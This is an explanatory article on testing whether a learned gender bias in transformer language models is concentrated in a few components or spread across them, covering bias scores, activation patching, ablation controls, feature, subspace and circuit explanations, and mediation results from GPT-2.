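# Tests for whether a learned bias is concentrated in a few parts of a model or spread across it

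## What a learned bias is and how researchers intervene on it

A learned bias is a systematic tilt that a model's outputs acquire through training, as measured by a stated score. A common example in research on language models is the prompt "The nurse said that". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a model that has learned to associate nursing with women gives "she" a higher probability than "he", although the prompt doesn't specify the nurse's gender. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses prompts of this kind to study gender bias.

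A learned bias may sit in a few parts of a network or be spread across all of it, and an auditor who wants to remove it needs to know which. Vig and colleagues sort the usual remedies by whether they change the training data, the training process or the model itself. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, point out that changing the model itself, by switching off neurons or erasing a concept from its internal vectors, spares developers from curating new data and fine-tuning on it. But each remedy assumes something about where the bias sits. Editing a few parts works if a few parts carry the bias. If the bias lies along several axes of the internal vectors, the auditor has to project the subspace those axes span out of every vector that passes through. If many parts can each produce the bias, retraining may be the only option left. An auditor who guesses wrong can certify a model that scores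 better on the test prompts but still shows the bias on other prompts, because other parts still produce it.

### Scoring the bias

A bias score turns the tilt into a number. Vig and colleagues divide the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the pronoun that fits it:

bias score = P(he | "The nurse said that") / P(she | "The nurse said that")

In the worked example, "he" has a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. The score is the first divided by the second, or about 0.14. A score of 1 means the two pronouns are equally likely, and a score below 1 means the stereotypical pronoun is more likely. For "The doctor said that", the score is the probability of "she" divided by that of "he".

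Other scores can be calculated from the same two probabilities. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) uses the log-ratio, log P(A) − log P(B), which is positive when word A is more probable. On this scale, two-to-one preferences for "he" and for "she" are equally far from zero, whereas their plain ratios are 2 and 0.5. Vig and colleagues also consider the difference between the probabilities, which is −19.3 percentage points in the nurse example.

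These scores can measure the same intervention differently because of how a model computes probabilities. The network first produces a raw number for each word, called its logit. It then exponentiates all the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results. That sum cancels in a ratio of two probabilities, so the natural log-ratio is the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she". If an intervention adds 1 to the logit of "he", the log-ratio rises by 1 on any prompt. The probability difference rises by about 6 percentage points in the nurse example, but by only about half a point on a prompt where both pronouns started with a tenth of those probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the log-ratio, which they call logit difference, because the parts of a network add to logits, and the effect on a probability depends on its starting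 value. The choice of metric can also change which parts of a network appear important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) applied both metrics to the same experiments on factual recall, and they gave different weight to the same token positions.

The log-ratio can make a damaged model look unbiased. An intervention that damages the model can push its predictions toward a uniform spread over all words, which makes "he" and "she" equally likely. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the individual answers as well as the difference between them.

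Researchers average over many prompts, and how they average affects the score. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) combines 51 sentence templates with 60 occupations. It averages the log-ratio over templates for each occupation, takes the absolute value, then averages over occupations. A female tilt for nurses therefore cannot cancel a male tilt for engineers, but opposite tilts in different templates for the same occupation can cancel. *Guilt by Association* (2026) subtracts the log-ratio on a matched control prompt to remove any general preference for one pronoun. Its measure covers only base models, those without instruction tuning, because instruction-tuned models give the pronouns negligible probability at that position.

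Researchers can also count the pronouns a model picks. Gao and Kreiss (2025) use both counts and probabilities in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*. If the model always outputs its most probable option, a 55-to-45 lean gives the same count as a 95-to-5 one. They also vary whether the prompt mentions gender or reads like a test question, because a score depends on the prompts as well as the model.

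A useful score must also distinguish removing a bias from removing factual knowledge. Veloso and Schütze separate factual gender, which is part of a word's meaning ("woman", "sister"), from stereotypical gender, which rests on social expectation ("nurse"). "She" is the right continuation of "The woman said that", so an intervention that brings both kinds of prompt to a ratio of 1 has removed knowledge of gender along with the bias. Detecting this requires a separate score for each kind of prompt.

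### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes their parts in a common notation. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

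A layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads. At each position, a head computes how much weight to give the current and earlier positions, and adds a transformed mixture of their contents to the stream. Heads are the only route by which anything about "nurse" can reach the position of "that", where the model predicts the pronoun. The second block, the MLP layer (Zhang and colleagues call it a feed-forward network), works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which responds to a pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector back, scaled by how strongly it responded. Leaving out some normalisation steps, a layer computes

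x_next = x + attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x))

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits. GPT-2 small, one of the models Vig and colleagues studied, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. It has 117 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

Since every block only adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum with one term per block, and a researcher can examine what a single term contributes to the preference for "she". A component is anything in this structure that a researcher can intervene on: a neuron, a head, an MLP layer, or an edge, which is the connection between two parts. Researchers can also work with a direction, a single axis in the space of stream vectors, to which many heads and neurons may write.

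### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on recorded activations to predict some property, such as whether the occupation in the prompt is stereotypically female. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it. Vig and colleagues note that a representation may contain the information by coincidence, and that it is hard to separate what the probe learned from what the model learned.

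Individual neurons are awkward to label because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to get cleaner units. It is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a frozen model. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers a, most of them zero, and its decoder builds a reconstruction x̂ from that list. Training minimises

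‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many large entries in a, and λ sets the balance. Zhang and colleagues say that a is usually 16 to 128 times as long as x. Each entry has a fixed direction in the decoder, and researchers call this unit a feature, hoping that it represents one concept. But reconstruction is imperfect, some entries never become active, and a broad feature can absorb a narrower one. The absence of a single "nurse means woman" feature may therefore be due to the autoencoder rather than the model under study.

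### Patching and ablation

To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations and watch the bias score. This requires access to the inside of the model, which is why most of the published work concerns models with public weights. The most controlled technique is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda give a procedure that carries over to the nurse prompt as follows:

1. Choose two similar prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "The man said that" and "The nurse said that".
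2. Run the model on the first prompt and save the activation of one component.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, overwrite that component's activation with the saved value, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the bias score with that of an untouched run on the second prompt, then repeat for the other components.

The change in the score is the component's indirect effect. Patching measures the effect of every difference between the two prompts, including unintended ones. For example, "man" differs from "nurse" in gender, but also because it doesn't name an occupation.

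Ablation, broadly, means removing a component by overwriting its value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the main variants. Zero ablation sets the value to zero, which may be a value that the component never takes on any real text. Mean ablation inserts the component's average over a set of inputs. If a neuron sits near +1 for some occupations and near −1 for the rest, no single input produces the average of about 0. Counterfactual ablation copies the value from a related prompt in which the relevant information is missing or different. The model does produce that value on the related prompt, but it may not naturally occur together with the model's other values, since one head now carries "man" while the rest of the stream still carries "nurse".

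A change in the score after ablation therefore combines two effects, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried. Spoofing is the effect of any false or contradictory information in the inserted value. To minimize spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which inserts the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least.

Even a careful patch between two natural runs can produce activations outside the natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show why with a two-dimensional example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from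 the origin and so outside the disc. This is harmless if later layers do not respond to the shift, but harmful if it activates pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, especially if those pathways happen to produce the output the researcher expected.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching can run in two directions, one to test whether a component is necessary for the tilt and the other to test whether it is sufficient. To test necessity, a researcher runs the nurse prompt and replaces the component's value with its value from a neutral prompt, such as "The person said that". If the tilt disappears, the component was necessary on those prompts. To test sufficiency, the researcher runs the neutral prompt and replaces the component's value with its value from the nurse run. If the tilt appears, the component was sufficient to produce it.

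Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and they explain why with logic gates. Suppose two heads both carry the link between nursing and women, and either alone produces the full bias, as in an OR gate. Removing just one changes nothing because the other still supplies the bias. A search by removal would therefore miss both heads, while a search by setting values would find both. If the bias instead needs both heads together, as in an AND gate, removal finds both and setting either one alone finds neither. Researchers call the OR case redundancy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls it overdetermination and treats it as a central problem for causal methods, because several incompatible explanations can each pass the test.

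Tests of sufficiency can also mislead. A component in a late layer receives everything that earlier layers computed, so copying in its value carries over the results of that computation. A late neuron can therefore pass the test even though the association with women entered the stream many layers before.

### Matched random controls

Removing almost anything from a network does some damage, so a change in the bias score is, by itself, weak evidence that the removed parts carry the bias. A matched random control repeats the intervention on the same number of randomly chosen components or directions. The original intervention should change the score more than this control does.

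Studies differ in how they match a control to the real intervention. *DV-Lens* (2026), which intervenes on columns of weight matrices, uses an equal number of other columns as its control, keeps the prompts, layers and evaluation rules the same, and rescales the random update to within 2.5% of the real one's size. It makes only one random draw per comparison, so it cannot show how much the control varies from draw to draw. For sparse autoencoder features, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) matches the number of features and their distribution over layers, so that only their link to the concept differs. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a study of harmful fine-tuning rather than social bias, compares a subspace with random ones of the same rank (number of independent directions). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*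 proposes a more drastic control: running the whole analysis on a copy of the network with randomised weights, where nothing the method finds can be due to training.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the usual control for a single direction, a random vector made by drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescaling the result to length one. In a space of thousands of dimensions, this vector is almost perpendicular to the direction under study, so comparing the two separates the effect of the direction from the effect of a change of that size.

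This control can look stronger or weaker than it should. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) warns that a purely random direction almost surely points away from the activations the model normally produces. Adding it may disrupt the predictions for reasons unrelated to the concept, which makes the control look too strong. The paper instead uses the directions of 20 other active features from the same autoencoder, applied at the same positions with the same magnitude.

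When the intervention deletes a direction instead of adding one, the random control tends to be too weak. A random direction in a stream d numbers wide holds on average 1/d of an activation's squared length. In the model Nadaf uses, d is 5,120, so deleting one random direction removes about 0.02% of the squared length. Deleting almost any direction the network uses would have a larger effect, whether or not that direction has anything to do with the bias. A fairer comparison deletes random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the chosen one.

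## Feature, subspace and circuit explanations, and what each means by "concentrated"

Researchers have three main ways to explain how a network carries a bias. In a feature explanation, a few directions in activation space carry the bias, and a person can say what each one represents. In a subspace explanation, a low-dimensional region of activation space carries it, and no axis within the region matters more than any other. In a circuit explanation, a small set of connected components computes it. The bias is concentrated in all three, but "concentrated" means few features in the first, few dimensions in the second, and few components and connections in the third.

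### Feature explanations

The idea that networks represent concepts as directions goes back to work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea its best-known general form, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Each feature i has a direction W_i and a strength x_i, and the activation vector is the sum

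h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

In a feature explanation of the nurse bias, a few terms in this sum produce the preference for "she". One term might stand for "female" and another for "caring profession". Deleting only those terms should remove the preference.

The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network. They use the third but say they are not attached to it. An auditor usually needs features to be understandable as well, because a direction that changes the bias score but has no recognisable meaning doesn't explain much.

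A network can also store more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. They trained a toy network to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also reads as about 0.31 of its neighbour. An auditor who deletes one feature's direction therefore also damages any feature with an overlapping direction.

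*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some features that way. Published counterexamples count against the strong form, but the weak form is hard to refute. Evidence that a model represents one concept as a direction does not show that it represents another that way. Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis can be tested only when researchers specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The definition matters for gender, for example. One study they cover looked for a direction that turns "king" into "queen", while another looked for gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question, and". A direction that encodes the gender of kings and queens may have little to do with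 the gender the model associates with nurses.

There are also theoretical arguments for the hypothesis. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) uses a theorem about next-token prediction to argue that a single matrix can account for both the success of linear probes and the similar offsets between pairs such as "men" and "women" or "king" and "queen". But such a theorem may not apply to the layer an auditor cares about. Lee and colleagues point out that two earlier, widely cited theoretical results apply only to the last layer, just before the model converts its activations into logits.

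### Subspace explanations

Some concepts may need several dimensions at once. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as a separate axis for each breed of dog. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible and does need several dimensions.

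Their main example is the days of the week, which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. No matter how a researcher rotates the axes, a point's position along one axis leaves at most two possible positions along the other, so the two coordinates are never independent. They are also active together for most days. The angle encodes the day, and calculating it takes both coordinates, so neither axis has a meaning of its own.

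Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", of which Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama 29. At the position of the day's name, they moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. They measured how far this shifted the logits toward the answer for the new day. In early layers, this two-dimensional change worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. The experiment shows that the circle is sufficient but not that it is necessary, because averaging the rest of the activation also removed any backup copies of the day. It also tested only calendar arithmetic, and a social bias may not have the same geometry.

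In a response included in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, one of the originators of the feature view, concedes that *Toy Models of Superposition* conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly. He now defines linear as meaning that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity but not its meaning. A circle representing the days of the week can satisfy both conditions. Each point on it defines a ray from the centre, and the ray through Tuesday means Tuesday at every intensity. A probe for Tuesday can therefore succeed, even though there are infinitely many such rays and none is privileged.

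Finding a direction that predicts a bias is not enough to decide between a feature and a subspace explanation. Suppose a model places occupations in a plane according to how female and how prestigious they seem, and the two associations are so entangled that no rotation makes them independent. Training a probe for gender will give one direction in that plane, training one for prestige will give another, and both results will be right. Olah suggests checking whether the representation is continuous. If "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, a single two-dimensional feature is a more natural explanation than a set of one-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues found something similar in Mistral 7B, where the representation of "very late on Monday" moved toward Tuesday.

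They are cautious about how common such features are. Their definition is purely statistical, so a feature can meet it without affecting the model's behaviour, and they had to loosen it to allow for degrees to apply it to real activations. They found few interpretable examples and do not know whether few exist or their search missed them.

### Circuit explanations

The circuits programme began with image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a "computational subgraph", meaning a set of features and the weighted connections between them. In the image classifier it studies, simple detectors for lines and short curves feed into better curve detectors, which feed into detectors for circles and other complex shapes. The weights are part of the explanation because a researcher can read from them how one detector builds on another.

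In language models, the parts of a circuit are often attention heads and MLP layers rather than features. Veloso and Schütze use a definition that also requires the subgraph to have a distinct function. By that standard, a list of the heads with the largest effects on the nurse prompt is not enough for a circuit explanation, which must also specify which parts detect the occupation, which heads carry that information to the position of "that", and which later parts raise the logit of "she".

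*Query Circuits* (2025) finds a 100-edge circuit in GPT-2 small for one six-token prompt taken from Vig and colleagues' work on gender bias, then uses sparse autoencoder features to describe what passes through each part. The circuit contains about 0.3% of the model's 32,491 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. In MLP layer 5, the most active gendered features all related to men, and no part of the circuit had only female features. However, a circuit for one prompt doesn't explain a bias that appears across hundreds of prompts, unless much the same edges produce the bias each time.

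*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) tests for a small circuit more directly, using a bias that sets "us" against "them". It ranks the edges by their estimated effect on the bias, keeps only the top-ranked ones and compares the bias score with the full model's. If the scores are close, a small set of edges is enough to produce the bias. The paper also examines which layers contain the high-ranked edges. This is a separate measure of concentration, because a bias might depend on very few edges scattered through every layer, or on thousands of edges in a single layer.

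### Concentration depends on the unit

A claim that a bias is concentrated is incomplete without a unit, such as the layer or the neuron. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that the neurons it links to bias are clustered in the deeper layers. This is concentration by layer, and it would still hold if those layers contained thousands of bias neurons, each with a small effect. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) specifies the neuron as its unit in the title.

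A small example shows how far the answer can depend on the unit. Take four neurons with activations (1, 1, 1, 1), and suppose that later layers read the bias along the direction u = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, which has length one. The reading is the sum of the products of matching entries:

½ + ½ + ½ + ½ = 2

Zeroing any one neuron lowers the reading to 1.5, so it removes a quarter of the bias. Projecting out u means subtracting the reading multiplied by u:

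(1, 1, 1, 1) − 2 × (½, ½, ½, ½) = (0, 0, 0, 0)

The reading is now 0. The bias is spread as evenly as possible over the neurons, but it has rank one. A researcher who tests one neuron at a time will report a distributed bias, and one who deletes directions will report a concentrated bias, without contradicting each other.

Zeroing a neuron deletes a direction along a coordinate axis, so a useful control is to delete a random direction v. This lowers the reading by 2(u·v)², and in four dimensions (u·v)² averages one quarter. The average drop is therefore 0.5, the same as for a single neuron, so no neuron in this example is a better target than a random direction.

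A count of coordinates is meaningful only in some parts of a network. If the axes are rotated so that the first one points along u, the activations become (2, 0, 0, 0) and a single coordinate carries the whole bias. Elhage and colleagues explain that rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights that read from and write to it gives an identical model. Counting the stream's coordinates therefore doesn't measure how concentrated a bias is. In an MLP layer, the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found that individual neurons predicted properties of the text better than random combinations of neurons did, which is evidence of this alignment.

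*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) works out which measurements stay the same when the coordinates change. Exact rank stays the same under any reversible linear change, including one that stretches some axes more than others. Angles between directions stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. The sparsity penalty that researchers use to train autoencoders stays the same only under reordering the features and flipping their signs.

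Rescaling an axis doesn't change exact rank, but real activations are noisy and usually vary at least a little in every direction. Researchers therefore estimate an effective rank, which gives less weight to directions with little variance but does depend on scale. Suppose activations vary equally along two axes. Stretching one axis tenfold gives it 99% of the variance, so the effective rank falls close to one although the exact rank is still two. Within an attention head, an arbitrary choice of scale can determine the result. Attention scores come from multiplying matching query and key coordinates and adding the products. In ordinary attention, multiplying a query coordinate by ten and dividing the matching key coordinate by ten therefore leaves the head's output unchanged, but it can change the effective rank of the queries.

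One component can also write a signal with many dimensions, which is the converse of the four-neuron example. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, an attention head compresses what it reads into a short vector, then multiplies that vector by an output matrix to write to the residual stream. The short vector's length is the stream's width divided by the number of heads in the layer. In GPT-2 small this is 768/12 = 64, so one head can write into up to 64 dimensions. Suppose a head writes along one direction for "nurse", another for "secretary" and a third for "librarian", and different neurons in later layers turn each of these into a preference for "she". Ablating the head removes the bias for all three occupations, but deleting one direction removes it for only one. The bias is concentrated in a single head but has rank three. A single MLP neuron cannot write a signal like this, because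 it always writes along the same fixed vector.

The answer also depends on which layers and token positions are tested. In the weekday experiments, the models copied the day to the final token at around layers 15 to 17. In later layers, interventions at the day's own position lost most of their effect. A researcher who patched only that position in a late layer might conclude that the circle was irrelevant.

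Leaving normalisation aside, the log-ratio between "he" and "she" depends only on the final vector's component along one fixed direction. Deleting that direction makes the two pronouns equally likely (apart from any constant offset), however many dimensions the bias occupied in earlier layers. It also removes pronoun preferences that reflect factual gender. Pronoun bias therefore has rank one at the last layer because of how it is scored, and only a test at earlier layers can show whether the network represents the bias in one dimension.

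### When the explanations compete

All three explanations can be true of the same bias. Suppose one head copies information from "nurse" to the position of "that" and writes it along a single direction, which matches a sparse autoencoder feature for "female". A circuit explanation describes how the information moves between positions, and a feature explanation describes what it represents. The feature's direction spans a one-dimensional subspace, so a rank-one subspace explanation differs from the feature explanation only in that it leaves the direction's meaning unspecified. *Query Circuits* combines circuit and feature explanations by labeling the parts of its circuit with features.

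The explanations compete when they predict different results for the same intervention. If a bias occupies a plane, with occupations spread evenly in a circle around the centre, deleting any axis in the plane removes, on average, half of the squared distance from the centre. A feature explanation predicts that one particular axis matters far more than the others. In a related test on Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues moved the weekday activation across a grid of points inside and outside the weekday circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle of the point. If a single axis had encoded the weekday, the answer would have changed only with movement along that axis.

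Feature and circuit explanations can also conflict. If the four-neuron example had 1,000 neurons, each adding a thousandth of the tilt along a shared direction, deleting that direction would remove the whole bias, as a feature explanation predicts. But keeping only the 100 most important neurons and ablating the rest would leave about a tenth of the tilt. If a small circuit of neurons computed the bias, most of the tilt would remain, so the circuit explanation is false here. The reverse is true of the single head that writes in three directions, since its bias comes from one component but can't be explained by one direction.

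Arguments about whether a bias is "localised" are often less substantial than they seem. If one team reports that a bias involves 400 neurons and another that it lies along one direction, they may have counted different units. They disagree only if their claims predict different results for some intervention.

### When there is no compact explanation

A bias may also have no compact explanation. The model might link nurses with women through one set of parts, secretaries through another and librarians through a third, with backups for each set and no direction shared among them. Removing any small set of features, dimensions or components would then leave most of the bias in place.

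The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the assumption that every mechanism in a network breaks down usefully into directions with specific functions. In the comments, its author says that a mechanism that is hard to describe this way would be evidence against the assumption, but that defenders could save it by making their definition of a feature vaguer, which he calls a common move. Likewise, almost no result can refute the claim that "a few features" carry a bias if the researcher may redefine a feature afterwards.

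Some evidence suggests that knowledge in language models can be very fragmented. In Anthropic's 2024 updates, Olah describes a sparse autoencoder with 13 million features. It had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the model also knew about small coffee shops in the city. He infers that there are probably more than a hundred times as many features still to find, most of them rare, and that researchers may never be able to isolate the rarest. A bias built from thousands of rare associations might look diffuse in the features of any autoencoder researchers can afford to train.

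Lee and colleagues describe a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations between words that often occur together, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. If stereotypes follow the same pattern, common occupations might share a gender direction that rare ones lack. A test that used only nurses, doctors and engineers would then make the bias look more compact than it is.

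Still, a failed search is weak evidence that no compact explanation exists, because the researcher may have looked for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate, which suggested that the model did not represent the board linearly. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers instead probed for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A search for a "nurses are women" direction could fail similarly if the model organises occupations by another property that predicts gender.

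## How concentrated the mediation effects are

To find out whether a few components carry a bias, a researcher can measure each component's effect and see how unevenly the effects are distributed. Vig and colleagues do this with causal mediation analysis, which separates a treatment's direct effect on an outcome from its indirect effect through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. In their example, a drug acts on a disease directly and also indirectly through aspirin, which some patients take for headaches the drug causes. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the prompt, the mediator is a component inside the network, and the outcome is the bias score.

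### Total, direct and indirect effects

On the prompt "The nurse said that", the bias score was about 0.14. When Vig and colleagues replace "nurse" with "man", the probability of "he" rises to 31.5% and that of "she" falls to 2.4%, so the score becomes 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

TE = score("man") / score("nurse") − 1 = 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

They divide by the original score because scores vary so much between prompts. Now let z be the activation of one component. The natural direct effect changes the word but holds z at the value it had for "nurse". The natural indirect effect keeps the word "nurse" but gives z the value it would have for "man":

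NDE = score("man", z from "nurse") / score("nurse") − 1

NIE = score("nurse", z from "man") / score("nurse") − 1

Each effect is then an average over prompts. The indirect effect is the proportional change in the score produced by the activation patching described earlier. In an invented example, patching one neuron raises the nurse score from 0.14 to 0.21, so its indirect effect is 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. If holding that neuron fixed while changing the word gives a score of 8.7, its direct effect is about 61.

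In a linear model the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but here they add up to about 62, while the total effect is 92.6. The neuron multiplies the score by 1.5 in both cases, which adds much more to a large score than to a small one.

The total effect also includes more than the stereotype. The score rises by a factor of about 7 from 0.14 to the neutral value of 1, then by a further factor of 13 from 1 to 13.1. The second increase reflects that a man is normally "he", which is the factual gender that Veloso and Schütze separate from stereotypical gender. A component with a large indirect effect may therefore carry the meaning of "man" and have little to do with the stereotype about nurses.

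### The evidence from GPT-2

To test neurons, Vig and colleagues made 2,873 prompts from 17 sentence templates and 169 occupations, and patched activations at the position of the occupation. To test attention heads, they used longer sentences from Winobias and Winogender, two datasets that test how models resolve pronouns. In the prompt "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and patched only the head's attention weights from the pronoun. This changes which positions the head attends to, but not the content at those positions.

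The heads with the largest effects in GPT-2 small were in the middle layers. A greedy search, which at each step adds the head that most increases the joint effect, needed only 10 of the 144 heads to match the effect of patching all of them. The first six heads it selected were in layers 4 and 5. Across the four model sizes compared, 6% to 8% of heads were enough on Winobias and 4% to 5% on Winogender. Of the three heads with the largest effects in GPT-2 small, one attended to the pronoun's stereotypical referent, another to the words just after that referent, and the third to the competing referent.

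The neurons with the strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. Patching about 4% of neurons matched the effect of patching all of them, and 57% of that group came from the embeddings and first layer. But this test favors early layers. Patching every coordinate of the embedding is the same as changing the word, so it must produce the total effect. A later patch at the same position comes after attention heads have already copied information about the occupation to other positions. The "neurons" are also coordinates of the vector that each layer passes on, rather than neurons inside an MLP layer, and the number of such coordinates counted depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

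Vig and colleagues ran the same tests on a GPT-2 small with random weights. On the occupation prompts, its total effect was 0.12, against 112.3 for the trained model, so training clearly produced the effect. The gap was much smaller on the pronoun datasets, where the random model scored 0.07 against the trained model's 0.25 on Winobias, and 0.05 against 0.10 on Winogender. One reason may be that they dropped sentences with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of the positive ones, which raises the average even in a model without any bias. Still, the random model did not show the cluster of strong heads in the middle layers.

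Two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet, also had a few heads with much larger effects than the rest. Results for models that fill in masked words were mixed. In BERT-large, the effects looked concentrated under one way of scoring the continuations but not under another.

### Adding up single effects

If components act independently, their separate effects should add up to the effect of patching them together. For attention heads they nearly did, with the sum differing from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. The gap was much larger for neurons. In GPT-2 small, their separate effects added up to 4.0, but their joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that heads work mostly independently and that neurons amplify each other.

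The ratio score probably accounts for part of this difference. If eleven neurons like the invented one above each multiply the score by 1.5, their separate effects add up to 5.5, but together they multiply the score by about 86, for a joint effect of about 85. Each neuron adds the same amount to the difference between the two logits regardless of the others, so nothing in the network is amplifying their effects. For small effects, like those on Winobias, adding and multiplying give nearly the same answer.

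A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Independent positive effects that add up to S can multiply the score by at most e^S. For GPT-2 small, the separate effects add up to 4.0, which allows a joint effect of at most e^4.0 − 1, or about 54, half of the measured one. For GPT-2 large, they add up to only 2.1, which allows a joint effect of about 7, but the measured one was 96.9. Averaging over prompts makes these limits approximate, but the larger model's neurons may well interact. Repeating the comparison with the log-ratio, on which independent contributions to the logits add up, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

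### Why "10 heads match all 144" is weaker than it sounds

Patching all 144 heads does not give the largest possible effect. Vig and colleagues report that most heads contribute little and that many reduce the effect, so the joint effect is what remains after heads with opposite effects have cancelled out. Suppose ten components have these effects, which add up without interacting:

30, 20, 10, 10, 5, −5, −5, −5, −5, −5

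The positive effects total 75 and the negative ones −25, so patching all ten components gives 50. Patching only the first two also gives 50, even though the other eight have effects too. Three of those eight add another 25 in the same direction as the first two, and the five negative ones happen to cancel it.

With stronger cancellation, the claim becomes almost uninformative. If the negative effects totalled −70, patching everything would give 5, and any one of the five positive components would match or exceed it. A small matching set is therefore good evidence of concentration only if the positive and negative totals are also known. The greedy search makes this worse because it picks heads that raise the effect and leaves the ones that lower it until last.

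The finding also shows only that the ten heads are sufficient to change the score, since other heads may be able to produce the bias without them.

### Three measures of concentration

The three measures below summarise a list of effects using absolute values, so that positive and negative effects cannot cancel. The absolute values in the list above add up to 100.

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest absolute effects divided by the sum of all of them. Here the top-1 share is 30%, the top-2 share is 50% and the top-4 share is 70%. The measure is easy to understand, but it depends on the choice of k.

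The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, is the average absolute difference between all pairs of values, divided by twice their mean. It is 0 when all effects are the same size. To calculate it, sort the n absolute effects from smallest to largest, multiply each by its rank and add up the results:

G = 2 × (sum of rank × effect) / (n × sum of effects) − (n + 1)/n

The sorted list is 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, and the sum of rank times effect is 735. So G = 1,470/1,000 − 1.1 = 0.37. The highest possible value for ten components is 0.9, which occurs when one component has the entire effect.

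The effective number estimates how many equally strong components would give the same degree of concentration:

N_eff = (sum of absolute effects)² / (sum of squared effects)

For this list, the measure is 100²/1,650, or about 6.1. It would be 1 if one component carried the whole effect and 10 if all ten had equal effects. By this measure, the bias that "two components match" is spread over about six components.

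Adding 90 components with zero effect raises the Gini coefficient from 0.37 to 0.94 but leaves the effective number at 6.1 and the top-2 share at 50%. A high Gini coefficient may therefore just mean that the network has many irrelevant parts. The coefficient is useful for comparing two biases in the same set of components, but much less useful for comparing a small network with a large one.

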